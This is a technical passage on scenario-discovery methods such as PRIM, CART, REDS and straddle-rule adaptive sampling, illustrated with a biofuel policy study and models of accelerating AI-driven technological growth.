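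Bryant and Lempert published a well-known example in 2010. They studied a policy under which the United States would get 25 percent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. Their Latin hypercube of 882 runs varied nine inputs, and the policy was unacceptably expensive in 89 of the runs. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for a software library, repeats the search with the same data. Its final box has three limits:

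| Input | Full range | Range in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost biomass supply, millions of tons | 450 to 1,000 | Below 756 |
| Price elasticity of transport demand | −0.8 to −0.2 | Above −0.42 |
| Price of fallback biomass, dollars per ton | 90 to 200 | Above 150 |

An elasticity near zero means people travel almost as much when fuel gets more expensive. An analyst might therefore call this scenario "scarce biomass and inflexible demand".

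### Coverage, density and interpretability

Suppose N₁ runs in the whole ensemble are of interest. A region contains n runs, of which n₁ are of interest. Then

coverage = n₁ / N₁

density = n₁ / n

The biofuel box contains 95 runs, 68 of which were too expensive. The whole ensemble has 89 such runs, so the box's coverage (called recall in machine learning) is 68/89, or 76 percent. Its density (precision) is 68/95, or 72 percent, compared with 10 percent for the whole ensemble.

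Interpretability has no agreed formula. The usual substitute is the number of restricted inputs, which are those whose range in the box is narrower than their full range:

restricted inputs = number of j for which a_j > L_j or b_j < U_j

Here a_j and b_j are the box's limits for input j, and L_j and U_j are the ends of that input's full range. The biofuel box restricts three of nine inputs. Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, cite advice to use no more than three or four regions, each defined by two or three uncertainties.

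Enlarging a box usually raises its coverage and lowers its density. Extra boxes or extra limits can improve both, but they make the result harder to explain. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, concluded that no all-purpose formula can combine coverage, density and interpretability. The algorithm should offer a range of good compromises for the user to choose from.

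### PRIM step by step

The most common search algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Friedman and Fisher published in 1999. It is patient in the sense that it removes only a few runs at a time:

1. Start with a box that contains every run.
2. For each input, consider cutting off the small fraction α of runs with the lowest values, or the same fraction with the highest. For an input made up of categories, consider dropping each category.
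3. Make the cut that scores best on an objective, such as the density of the remaining box.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the box contains only some minimum number of runs, often 5 percent of the ensemble.
5. Try pasting thin slices back onto the box, and keep any that do not lower its density.
6. Choose one box from the whole series of nested boxes, which is called the peeling trajectory.
7. Remove the runs in that box from the data and start again, until the search finds no further box worth keeping.

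The efficiency condition of the SIE model, g_ν > g_R, illustrates the peeling. Suppose a very large ensemble spreads both growth rates evenly on linear axes, so that the condition holds in 70 percent of the runs. With α at 10 percent, PRIM compares four cuts. Removing the lowest values of g_ν raises the density to 78 percent, and removing the highest values of g_R raises it to 72 percent. The other two cuts lower it. PRIM therefore removes the lowest values of g_ν, and does the same at every later step.

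| Cuts made | Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All runs | 100% | 70% |
| 1 | g_ν above 0.58 | 100% | 78% |
| 2 | g_ν above 0.72 | 99% | 86% |
| 3 | g_ν above 0.85 | 96% | 93% |
| 4 | g_ν above 0.97 | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | g_ν above 1.08 | 83% | 99% |
| 6 | g_ν above 1.17 | 76% | 100% |

Pasting could then move the last limit from 1.17 back to 1.15, which raises coverage to 77 percent and leaves density at 100 percent. In practice the gain is often this small. Arzamasov and Böhm (2019) found in *REDS* that pasting had a negligible effect in their experiments, and many studies leave it out.

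None of these boxes restricts g_R, the growth of research labor, although the condition depends on it. An analyst who looked only at the final box could wrongly conclude that g_R is irrelevant.

Density alone is a poor objective for PRIM when some inputs are categories, such as a switch between versions of an equation. Dropping a category can remove a third of the runs at once, and a cut that large often raises density more than a thin slice does. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, tested two alternatives that Friedman and Fisher had suggested. One divides the increase in density by the number of runs removed, and the other also multiplies the result by the number of runs that remain.

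With the biofuel data, whose inputs are all continuous, the first alternative gave almost the same boxes as plain density. The choice made a clear difference in 20,000 runs of a European energy model with 46 inputs, some of them categorical, where both alternatives produced boxes with higher coverage and density. One of the alternatives has since become the default in the most widely used software.

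Step 7, which repeats the search on the remaining cases, is important for outcomes that can arise in more than one way. For example, an SIE fails to occur if either the efficiency condition or the capability condition fails. In Tadepalli's random draws, 51 percent are not SIEs, and efficiency fails in 44 percent. A region that captured every efficiency failure would cover 86 percent of the cases without an SIE, and an analyst might stop there. But after those draws are removed, one in eight of the remaining draws is still not an SIE, always because capability returns are too low. A second search could find that these failures occur mostly where the task-length index k and the substitution parameter σ are low.

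In the biofuel study, EMA Workbench removed the first box and then searched the remaining 787 runs, 21 of which were too expensive. The best new box had a density of only 35 percent, so those 21 runs had no simple common explanation.

### A diagonal boundary and upright boxes

The edges of a PRIM box are always parallel to the axes, so no box can match the diagonal boundary g_ν = g_R.

The size of the mismatch is easy to calculate. The box "g_ν above 0.895" takes up (2.02 − 0.895)/1.60, or 70.3 percent, of the rectangle, the same share as the true region. It wrongly includes a triangle in which g_ν is above 0.895 but g_R is higher still. The two short sides of this triangle are 1.15 − 0.895 = 0.255 long, so its area is 0.0325, or 4.0 percent of the rectangle's 0.816. The density is therefore

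(70.3 − 4.0) / 70.3 = 94%

The box also misses a triangle of the same size, where g_ν is between 0.64 and 0.895 but g_R is lower still. The box's coverage is therefore also 94 percent.

An analyst who wants no false positives can use the box "g_ν above 1.15", because g_R never exceeds 1.15. This is the largest box that contains no failures, and it has a density of 100 percent and a coverage of 0.87/1.125, or 77 percent. The box "g_ν above 0.64" has full coverage but a density of 82 percent.

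More boxes can approximate the diagonal with a staircase. Adding the box in which g_ν is between 0.895 and 1.15 and g_R is below 0.895 raises the coverage from 77 to 89 percent, still without any failures. Two more boxes bring it to 94 percent, and another four to 97. Each round halves the uncovered share but doubles the number of boxes, and a reader given eight rules would have trouble recognizing that together they approximate g_ν > g_R.

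A better solution is to give the algorithm the ratio g_ν/g_R as an extra input. This requires a new column in the table but no new runs. The box "ratio above 1" then has 100 percent coverage and density, and restricts only one quantity. The whole SIE region also becomes one box if the table includes both returns, r_E and r_C.

The analyst knows the right ratio from the equations in the SIE model, but has to guess for a more complicated model. Ratios or differences of inputs in the same units are reasonable candidates. Each extra column increases the chance of finding an accidental pattern, so it is better to add a few well-motivated combinations than all possible combinations.

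PCA-PRIM, which Dalal and colleagues introduced in 2013, searches for such combinations automatically. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to rotate the axes before PRIM starts peeling. The limits then apply to weighted sums of inputs, which are harder to explain. According to ter Horst and colleagues, the method also works poorly with categorical inputs. Because it applies one rotation to the entire input space, it can't follow a boundary that changes direction.

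### CART step by step

Classification and Regression Trees (CART), published by Breiman and colleagues in 1984, divide up the whole input space instead of trimming one box. CART measures how mixed a group of runs is by its Gini impurity:

impurity = 1 − Σ f_i²

where f_i is the share of runs with label i. With two labels and a density of p, this equals 2p(1 − p), which is zero for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mixture. The algorithm works as follows:

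1. For every input and every possible threshold, split the runs into those below the threshold and those above it. Average the impurity of the two groups, weighted by size.
2. Make the split with the lowest average.
3. Split each of the resulting groups in the same way.
4. Stop splitting a group when it is pure, when a further split would leave too few runs on one side, or when the tree reaches a chosen depth.
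5. Follow the splits from the top of the tree to each final group. The thresholds along the way are the limits of a box.
6. Keep the boxes in which most runs are of interest.

For the efficiency condition, the impurity of the whole ensemble is 0.42. Splitting g_R in the middle of its range reduces it only to 0.40. The best split, at a g_ν of about 0.92, reduces it to 0.14. The upper side of that split is a box with 93 percent coverage and 95 percent density, close to PRIM's result. CART then keeps cutting smaller boxes along the diagonal unless a stopping rule prevents it.

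CART is greedy, choosing each split for the largest immediate improvement. It also uses up the data quickly. If every split halves the group, only about 6 percent of the runs remain after four splits. PRIM with α at 5 percent can make about 54 cuts before its box holds that few runs, so one bad cut does less harm.

The biofuel data show the effect. EMA Workbench required each CART group to contain at least 5 percent of the runs, or 44. CART produced eight boxes, only one of which had a density above one half. That box had a coverage of 61 percent and a density of 64 percent. It restricted the elasticity of demand and the price of fallback biomass, but not the supply of low-cost biomass, one of the three inputs in the PRIM box. The box contained 84 runs, too few to split into two groups of 44, so CART could not add another limit.

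### How the two compare

Lempert, Bryant and Bankes first compared PRIM and CART for scenario discovery in 2008, using simple geometric shapes in 3 and 10 dimensions. According to Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen's summary, the comparison found neither algorithm superior. PRIM can restrict too many inputs or merge separate regions into one box, though the user can often correct this. CART can produce too many boxes to interpret, some of them lopsided.

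Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen's own comparison was also inconclusive. They used 286 runs of a model of the world economy, sorted into five types of future and a group for the rest. Running PRIM once for each type gave five short descriptions of varying quality, while CART divided the runs into 15 boxes. They recommend using several methods and combining their results.

CART has a practical advantage when there are more than two labels. An analyst could label each run of the SIE model by whether it meets both conditions, only the efficiency condition, only the capability condition, or neither, and CART would handle all four labels in a single search. Ordinary PRIM needs a separate search for each label, and the resulting boxes may overlap.

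Most of these comparisons used test cases that later researchers rarely reused, so Ter Horst and colleagues built a library of eight standard shapes with known boundaries. They also blurred the edges, because real models often have a zone of mixed outcomes instead of a sharp boundary. Points just outside the true region get the label "of interest" with a probability that falls exponentially with their distance from it.

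They tried the library on two flat shapes, using a Latin hypercube of 10,000 points for each. One was a rectangle rotated 45 degrees, and the other was a barbell, with two round ends joined by a narrow bar. Besides PRIM and CART, they tested HHCART(D), an oblique tree related to CART that can split the space along slanted lines.

| Shape | Method | Regions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
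| Rotated rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Rotated rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Rotated rectangle | Oblique tree | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | Oblique tree | 1 | 88% | 79% |

The oblique tree failed to find the four slanted lines that describe the rotated rectangle exactly, even though it can split along slanted lines. At each step it tests only a limited set of directions and takes the best immediate split, without accounting for how later splits will fit with it. Its single region for the barbell needed four inequalities, each involving a weighted sum of both inputs. A deeper tree reached 83 percent on both measures, but with three regions and seven inequalities.

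Ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM remains the best choice for scenario discovery, but that depends on how much one values having few boxes. The harmonic mean of coverage and density, a common way to combine them, is 79 percent for PRIM on both shapes. For CART it is 77 percent on the rectangle and 83 percent on the barbell. CART described the barbell somewhat better but used two extra boxes. Both shapes have only two inputs, so people can inspect the results by eye, but the results provide little evidence about models with dozens of inputs.

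### Testing whether the limits are real

PRIM always returns a box, even if the labels are random. In a small ensemble, it can easily restrict an input that has no effect. Suppose 30 percent of 200 runs are of interest and α is 5 percent, so each slice contains ten runs. If the labels are random, a slice has a 2.8 percent chance (0.7¹⁰) of containing no runs of interest. With six inputs, PRIM compares 12 slices at the first step, and the chance that at least one contains no runs of interest is about 29 percent. With 33 inputs, it compares 66 slices, and the chance is about 85 percent.

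Bryant and Lempert introduced two tests for such accidents in 2010. The quasi-p-value test examines one limit at a time:

1. Remove the limit from the box, keep all the others, and compute the density p of the larger box.
2. Count the runs in the original box (n) and the runs of interest among them (n₁).
3. Calculate the probability of finding at least n₁ runs of interest among n runs if each had a probability p of being one:

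P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(n−i), summed from i = n₁ to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. A high value means that the limit adds little.

The biofuel box originally had a fourth limit, which excluded the lowest production costs. With that limit, the box contained 87 runs, 67 of them too expensive. Without it, the box contains 95 runs, 68 of them too expensive, so p is 0.716. If 87 runs each had that probability of being too expensive, 67 or more would be too expensive about 16 percent of the time. EMA Workbench therefore dropped the limit. The same calculation gives a probability of about 5 in a million for the limit on biomass supply, and far less for the other two.

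These are only "quasi" p-values because PRIM chose each limit to raise the objective, but the calculation treats the limit as fixed in advance. This makes chance patterns look more significant than they are.

The resampling test checks whether the search consistently restricts the same inputs. It repeats the search on random subsets of the runs, takes from each repetition the box whose coverage or density is closest to that of the original, and counts how often each input is restricted. In ten repetitions with the biofuel data, the three inputs of the final box were restricted every time. Production cost was restricted in nine, two other inputs in two, and the remaining three in none.

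The tests disagree about production cost. All the subsets come from the same 882 runs, so a chance pattern in those runs can appear in most of the subsets. A fresh ensemble would be a stronger test. Arzamasov and Böhm define a measure called consistency, which compares the boxes from two ensembles of equal size. It divides the volume the boxes share by the total volume they cover, then averages this ratio over many such pairs. For example, if one ensemble gives the box "g_ν above 0.85" and another gives "g_ν above 0.97", the boxes share 1.05 of the 1.17 they cover together, a ratio of 90 percent.

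### Searching with few runs

As PRIM peels, each slice contains fewer runs than the last. With N runs, the slices considered after k cuts contain about

α × (1 − α)ᵏ × N

runs each. With 400 runs and α at 5 percent, that is 20 at the start and about 7 after 20 cuts. If half the runs in a slice are of interest, an estimate from seven runs has a standard error of 19 percentage points, so PRIM often cuts on the wrong side.

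REDS, short for Rule Extraction for Discovering Scenarios, adds a surrogate to reduce these errors:

1. Fit an accurate machine-learning model, such as a random forest, to the real runs.
2. Draw a much larger set of new points from the same input distribution.
3. Label the new points with the fitted model.
4. Run PRIM on the new points.

A random forest averages many decision trees, so it predicts well but has too many rules for a person to interpret. REDS therefore uses PRIM to summarize the forest's predictions as a readable box of input ranges. In Arzamasov and Böhm's experiments, REDS needed 50 to 75 percent fewer simulations on average than ordinary methods to get results of the same quality.

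REDS helps as long as the surrogate's errors are smaller than the sampling errors it removes. Like any surrogate method, it can't make up for a region that the real runs missed. With REDS, PRIM computes coverage and density from the surrogate's predictions, so an analyst should recompute both on real runs that were not used to fit the surrogate.

### Where the search misleads

Two analysts with the same peeling trajectory can report different scenarios. In the table for the efficiency condition, one might pick "g_ν above 0.85" for its coverage and the other "g_ν above 1.17" for its purity. Neither would be wrong, but if each published only one box, their readers would get different ideas of where the condition starts to hold. Publishing the whole trajectory avoids this.

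Arzamasov and Böhm give an example in which choosing a box by formula makes the result depend on an arbitrary bound. Suppose an outcome is certain when an input is below 1, gets steadily less likely between 1 and 2, and never occurs above 2. The input ranges from 0 to an upper bound h. A standard score that rewards both size and density is higher for the box from 0 to 1 if h is below 3, and for the box from 0 to 2 if h is above 3. Both boxes are visible in a PRIM trajectory for any h, because the trajectory's slope changes at each box.

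If an outcome occurs in ten of 1,000 runs and the smallest allowed box contains 50 runs, no box can have a density above 20 percent. Allowing smaller boxes makes the box's limits depend on only a few runs. It is better to run the model more times near those ten points.

PRIM is not particularly useful when many runs are of interest, as Kwakkel (2017) notes in *The Exploratory Modeling Workbench*. In a version of the Lake Problem, high pollution was so common that Kwakkel searched for the runs with low pollution instead. In the SIE model, the efficiency condition holds so often that a box with no limits has a density of 70 percent. Searching for the failures gives the box "g_ν below 0.895", which has a coverage and a density of 87 percent. This box has the same edge as "g_ν above 0.895" and misclassifies the same runs, but its scores are lower than that box's 94 percent because the errors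 make up a larger share of a smaller region.

Like other algorithms that improve a solution one step at a time, PRIM can get stuck, for example on local optima, plateaus or ridges (Kwakkel and Cunningham, 2016, *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*). *Unsupervised Bump Hunting Using Principal Components* (2014) cites work by Polonik and Wang showing that PRIM can fail when there are many inputs and the outcome is concentrated in two or more separate regions. Kwakkel and Cunningham apply PRIM many times to random selections of model runs and inputs, then keep every box that no other box beats on both coverage and density.

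**The outcome threshold.** Labeling runs by whether an outcome passes a threshold can give nearly identical runs opposite labels. This happens even when the threshold has a clear meaning, as it does in the SIE model. In the long run, each additional percent of cumulative research in that model changes the growth rate of AI technology by r* − 1 percent, where r* is the lower of the two returns, so growth speeds up when r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Runs with an r* of 0.99 and 1.01 get opposite labels, although each additional percent of research changes their growth rates by only 0.01 percent in opposite directions.

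Most thresholds are less natural; for example, nothing in a cost model determines when a policy becomes "unacceptably" expensive. OSeMOSYS-RDM's *PRIM Analysis*, the manual for an energy-planning tool, advises analysts to test how sensitive the boxes are to the threshold. For the efficiency condition, requiring r_E to exceed 1.1 instead of 1 would move the edge of the balanced box from 0.895 to 0.98.

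Coverage and density are shares of runs, so they depend on how the design distributes those runs. The table shows both measures for the same box, "g_ν above 0.895".

| How the runs are spread | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly on linear axes | 94% | 94% |
| Evenly on logarithmic axes | 89% | 93% |
| By Tadepalli's distributions | 84% | 90% |
| Evenly on linear axes, with g_ν up to 4 | 98% | 98% |

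In the last row, the box seems to improve only because the wider range adds runs far above the boundary, where the condition always holds. Although the box has a density of 94 percent, the efficiency condition has only about a 50 percent chance of holding when g_ν is just above 0.895, because g_R is equally likely to be higher or lower on linear axes.

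## Adding runs near the boundary between regimes

A regime boundary is the surface in the input space where a model's behavior changes qualitatively. For the efficiency condition of the SIE model, it is the line g_ν = g_R. A fixed space-filling design puts few runs near this line because it spreads them over the whole box before any outcome is known. Of 1,000 runs spread evenly on linear axes, only about 63 have g_ν within 0.05 of g_R. Most of the others have neighbors with the same outcome, so they do little to locate the boundary.

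Adaptive sampling uses the results of earlier runs to decide where to put later ones. It can map a boundary with far fewer runs, but it can also miss regions that the first runs did not reveal.

### Bisection along one input

Suppose an analyst holds g_R at 0.86 and wants to find the value of g_ν at which the efficiency condition starts to hold. The condition fails at the bottom of the range, 0.42, and holds at the top, 2.02. It also holds at the midpoint, 1.22, so the threshold is between 0.42 and 1.22. The next midpoints are 0.82 (fails), 1.02 (holds), 0.92 (holds) and 0.87 (holds). After these seven runs, the analyst knows that the threshold is between 0.82 and 0.87. Seven evenly spaced runs would have left an interval more than five times as wide.

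The gap widens quickly because each new run of bisection halves the interval containing the threshold, while even spacing has to roughly double its total number of runs to do the same. Bisection narrows the interval to a thousandth of the range in 12 runs, compared with about 1,000 for even spacing.

Bisection requires two starting points with different outcomes, and it finds only one threshold even if there are several. It also doesn't extend easily to more inputs because, as Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005) point out in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, the solution is then a set of surfaces instead of a set of points, so two runs no longer bracket a single answer. An analyst could still bisect on one input while holding the others fixed, but with six inputs and ten levels for each of the five fixed ones, this would take 100,000 separate searches, or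 1.2 million runs at 12 runs per search.

### The straddle rule

Bryan and colleagues instead fit a surrogate to all the runs so far and use it to choose the next one. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, which treats the outcomes at any set of points as jointly normal. For an untried point x, it gives both a prediction m(x) and a standard deviation s(x):

m(x) = cᵀ C⁻¹ y

s(x)² = v − cᵀ C⁻¹ c

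Here y lists the run outcomes minus their average, and C is the table of covariances between the runs. The list c holds the covariances between x and each run, and v is the variance of the outcome before any runs. If the model has no random noise, s is zero at every existing run and grows with distance from them.

The search then works as follows:

1. Run the model on a small space-filling design and store a continuous outcome, such as r_E.
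2. Fit the Gaussian process.
3. Draw a large number of candidate points at random from the whole box.
4. Score each candidate with the straddle rule, where t is the threshold:

   straddle(x) = 1.96 × s(x) − |m(x) − t|

5. Run the model at the candidate with the highest score.
6. Add the result to the ensemble and return to step 2.
7. Stop when the budget runs out, the estimated boundary stops moving, or no candidate has a positive score.

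The factor 1.96 comes from the 95 percent interval of a normal distribution. A score is positive when the interval around the prediction includes the threshold, so the surrogate does not yet determine which side the point is on. Four hypothetical candidates for the efficiency condition, where t is 1, show how the rule balances closeness to the threshold and uncertainty.

| Candidate | Predicted r_E | Standard deviation | Score |
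|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| B | 1.30 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| C | 1.05 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| D | 2.00 | 0.20 | −0.61 |

The rule picks B because it is in a poorly explored part of the box, even though the predictions for A and C are closer to the threshold. The prediction for D is just as uncertain as the one for B, but D's r_E is almost certainly above 1.

An analyst with several computers can choose a batch of points to run in parallel. The standard deviation depends on where the runs are but not on their outcomes, so a program can update it after choosing each point and keep the old predictions until the batch finishes.

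*Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) replaces the fixed multiplier of 1.96 with a random one, drawing the multiplier's square from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom at every step. The multiplier is below 1.2 about half the time, which favors points near the estimated boundary, and above 1.96 about 15 percent of the time, which favors unexplored areas.

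### How many runs it saves

Bryan and colleagues counted the runs that each rule needed to put 99 percent of test points on the correct side of a boundary for the functions with two inputs, and 95 percent for the function with four.

| Rule for choosing the next run | 2 inputs, smooth | 2 inputs, with jumps | 4 inputs, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 617 | 7,727 | 6,254 |
| Most uncertain side of the boundary | Over 10,000 | Over 10,000 | 6,121 |
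| Largest standard deviation | 207 | 4,306 | 2,320 |
| Straddle | 106 | 963 | 1,265 |

The straddle rule needed between a fifth and an eighth as many runs as random choice. The rule in the third row, which chooses the largest standard deviation, is a more relevant comparison because it spreads runs evenly over the box, much as a space-filling design does. Straddle needed about half as many runs as that rule on the smooth functions and less than a quarter as many on the function with jumps. If each run took an hour, the difference with four inputs would be about 44 days of computing.

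Closeness to the boundary isn't enough as a criterion for choosing new runs. Once the rule in the second row found one point on the boundary, it kept choosing points nearby and left the rest of the box unexplored.

The team also used the straddle rule on a seven-input model of the early universe, to find every combination of inputs compatible with measurements of the cosmic microwave background. An earlier study had used a grid of 5.6 million points. With about 600,000 runs, the straddle search put almost eight times as many runs as the grid in the main region of good fits. It also put 5,488 runs in a separate region where the grid had none, though the search started from several hundred thousand random runs, which may have helped find that region. Choosing each point took 20 seconds, compared with about three minutes to run the model.

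### Outcomes that jump

A Gaussian process tends to smooth over sudden jumps. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, tested the straddle rule on a four-input model of a genetic switch whose final state changes abruptly from one type to another. They measured success by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of coverage and density for the predicted region. With 250 runs, the straddle rule did not reach a score of 0.95 from any of 200 starting designs.

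Methods that predicted only which side of the boundary a point falls on did much better. Betti and colleagues fitted a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a surface between two groups of points, as far as possible from both. Their program moves simulated particles along this surface, selects a well-spread subset of the particles' positions and runs the model there. On the genetic switch, theirs was the only method that reached 0.99 in more than a negligible share of trials.

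This seems to conflict with Bryan and colleagues' finding that the straddle rule handles large jumps. But their two-input function with jumps took 963 runs, nine times as many as the smooth one, so the rule may need more runs on such functions than a slow model allows. In the SIE model, searching on the logarithms of r_E and r_C avoids the problem.

Choosing the points closest to a classifier's estimated boundary can also miss whole stretches of the true one. This happened on a winding boundary with two inputs, where the largest distance between the estimated and true boundaries was greater than with space-filling points. On an even more winding boundary, space-filling points gave the best results early in the search. Betti and colleagues suggest starting with a larger initial design if the analyst expects such a shape.

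### Sampling again around PRIM boxes

Scenario discovery can also guide new runs. In *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues studied whether more vegetation would reduce stress among people walking in Copenhagen. They varied the shares of the view taken up by buildings and by people, and the walker's extraversion. They counted a future as vulnerable if stress rose despite the extra vegetation.

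One study fitted a Gaussian process to a Latin hypercube of 100 runs. It used this surrogate to predict the outcomes at a much larger set of points, ran PRIM on the predictions, and then ran the real model at a new point inside the resulting box or on its border. After 50 such steps, the surrogate correctly classified 192 of 200 separate test runs, compared with 188 for a version that sampled only the borders.

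These figures are less impressive than they look, because only 19 of the 200 futures were vulnerable. Labeling every future "not vulnerable" would have classified 181 correctly. The study also didn't compare the method with an ordinary Latin hypercube of 150 runs, so it doesn't show how much the adaptive steps contributed. Torres Lahoz and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and call for tests on other models.

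### Searching for new kinds of behavior

A boundary search refines a distinction the analyst has already made, so it can't be expected to find a third kind of behavior that nobody has defined. To look for one, the analyst can choose inputs by how unusual their outcomes are.

A space-filling design spreads inputs evenly, but the outcomes can still be uneven. If 99 percent of the input space leads to steady growth, about 99 percent of the runs will show it. A simple way to cover the range of outcomes more evenly is to divide it into bins, find the bins with few runs, and add runs near the inputs that produced those outcomes.

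Islam and Pruyt (2016), in *Scenario generation using adaptive sampling*, developed a method of this type for models whose outcomes are paths over time. They used a path's roughness to describe how complicated its behavior was, and tested the method on a model of resource scarcity. An earlier conference paper, *Adaptive sampling to explore the behavioral spectrum of system dynamics models*, applied adaptive sampling to a previously studied model of mineral and metal scarcity and found behaviors that random sampling had missed.

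Such a search can find surprising behaviors, but some of them may be errors in the model at extreme inputs. An analyst should examine what produces each new behavior before treating it as a possible future.

### Growth models and the length of a simulation

An adaptive search concentrates runs wherever the label changes, so a badly chosen label leads it to map the wrong boundary very precisely. This is a particular danger in models of accelerating growth. Consider the equation

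x′ = g × x^(1+ε), with x(0) = 1

where x is the level of technology, x′ its rate of change and g its initial growth rate. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, take this equation from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), where it describes AI progress after AI has taken over all AI research.

The growth rate at any time is g × x^ε. It rises with x if ε is positive, stays constant if ε is zero, and falls if ε is negative, so the regime boundary is at ε = 0. For any other ε, the solution is

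x(t) = (1 − εgt)^(−1/ε)

When ε is positive, x becomes infinite at time T = 1/(εg). The results below are from a ten-year simulation with g = 0.5 per year.

| ε | x after 10 years | Growth rate after 10 years | x becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 58 | 0.33 | Never |
| 0 | 148 | 0.50 | Never |
| 0.05 | 315 | 0.67 | 40 years |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 1.00 | 20 years |
| 0.15 | 10,300 | 2.00 | 13 years |
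| 0.2 | Infinite | Infinite | 10 years |

If the analyst labels a run explosive only when x becomes infinite within the simulation, the boundary appears to be at ε = 0.2. All runs with ε between 0 and 0.2 are wrongly labeled non-explosive, even though their growth is accelerating. In a simulation of H years, the apparent boundary is at ε = 1/(gH), which falls to 0.04 for a 50-year simulation but stays above zero for any finite H.

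The apparent boundary, unlike the real one, also depends on g. In a ten-year simulation, the apparent boundary is at 0.4 when g is 0.25 and at 0.1 when g is 1. An algorithm such as PRIM would therefore identify a high g as a condition for explosive growth, although g only determines how soon the explosion occurs.

A better way to label a run is to divide the change in the logarithm of its growth rate by the change in the logarithm of x, which gives ε itself. In the run with ε = 0.1, the growth rate doubles while x grows 1,024-fold, so the result is ln 2 / ln 1,024, or 0.1. This works for a simulation of any length and provides a continuous outcome for the straddle rule, with a threshold of zero.

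In a more complicated model, the growth rate may rise for a while and then fall, so Tadepalli defines an SIE as a growth rate that keeps rising as technology advances without limit. In that model, the same conditions also make technology infinite in finite time, so the two definitions agree. In the long run, β × (r* − 1) plays the role of ε, where r* is the lower of the two returns. If β is about 1, the baseline r* of 1.07 corresponds to an ε of about 0.07. With g at 0.5, the blow-up would take about 29 years, so a ten-year simulation would miss it. Labeling each run by whether r* exceeds 1 avoids this problem.

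Explosive runs often end in an error because computers cannot store infinite values. Discarding these runs as crashes would remove the behavior the analyst wants to study. Using the formula for x(t) can also hide that behavior. With g and ε both at 0.5, x becomes infinite after four years, but the formula gives 0.44 for year ten, which looks like a decline.

The usual solution is to stop a run when x reaches a cap and record the time. Reaching the cap is not enough to define an explosion, though. With g at 0.5, ordinary exponential growth passes a million after 28 years, and even a run with ε = −0.01, whose growth is slowing, passes it within 30.

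The right time horizon depends on the question. Ten years is enough to test whether x passes a given level within a decade. If that level is 10,000, a run with ε = 0.1 correctly counts as a "no". Testing whether growth accelerates requires a label that doesn't depend on the horizon. Reporting "explosive within ten years" instead of "explosive" keeps readers from confusing the two questions.

Li and colleagues give another reason not to rely on infinite values. They added a fixed delay to the equation before new AI systems start helping with research, and proved that x then stays finite at all times, however short the delay. A test for infinite values would therefore label every run of this model as non-explosive, even though growth can still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay and their central values for the other inputs, the logarithm of x doubles about every six months.

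### Waiting times with no average

Runs just above the boundary have long waits, which makes the average waiting time meaningless in many ensembles. If g is 0.5 and the design spreads ε evenly between 0 and 0.5, the waiting time T exceeds t years when ε is below 2/t. The share of runs still waiting after t years is therefore 4/t for t above 4. Half of the runs wait more than 8 years, 20 percent more than 20 years, and 4 percent more than 100 years.

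A distribution whose tail falls as slowly as 1/t has an infinite mean, so the ensemble average keeps rising as the analyst adds runs. With ε at the midpoints of equal slices, the average wait is 26 years for 100 runs, 35 for 1,000 and 45 for 10,000, while the median stays at 8.

Li and colleagues proved that the mean is infinite whenever ε is uncertain and its probability density is continuous and positive at ε = 0. This also holds in their version of the model where improvements arrive at random times. In that version, the mean is finite when ε is known and positive, so the infinite mean comes from uncertainty about ε, not from the random timing.

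Li and colleagues' numerical example starts with software that doubles about every 4.5 months and uses a published range for the returns to research. Among the cases that end in an explosion, the median wait is 17 months, but 15 percent take more than five years and 7 percent more than ten. They stress that these numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not a forecast. An analyst with such an ensemble should report the median and the share of runs beyond certain dates instead of the mean.

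### Missed islands and distorted shares

An outcome may occur in two or more separate regions. If the first runs find only one, an adaptive search may use all the remaining runs to refine that region's boundary. Betti and colleagues acknowledge that their method refines a region the initial design has found but has no obvious way to discover another. In the thesis *A dependent sampling approach to Scenario Discovery*, van Droffelaar (2020) tested samplers that move step by step toward an outcome of interest. With 50 inputs and two regions, a sampler with a single chain of steps found only one region because its steps were too short to reach the other. Van Droffelaar recommends using several chains.

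A poor surrogate makes this risk worse. If the Gaussian process underestimates how quickly the outcome can change, its standard deviations are too small everywhere. All scores may then turn negative while an island is still undiscovered, and the search stops too early.

Reserving some of the later runs for space-filling points protects against both problems, because those points don't depend on the surrogate. Suppose the budget is 300 runs, of which 100 form the initial design, and an island fills 1 percent of the box. If the other 200 runs all go to the known boundary, the chance of missing the island is about 37 percent. Spreading half of them over the whole box lowers it to about 13 percent.

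Koratikere, Leifsson and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Global Modeling using Neural Networks with Deep Ensembles and Space-filling Sequences*, alternated one space-filling run with one run where their surrogate was least certain. On a standard test function with three inputs, this mixture had nearly the same median error as space-filling runs alone, and its error varied least between repetitions. Choosing only the most uncertain points did worse. They measured error over the whole box, not at a boundary, but the result suggests that reserving half the runs for targeted sampling adds little overall error.

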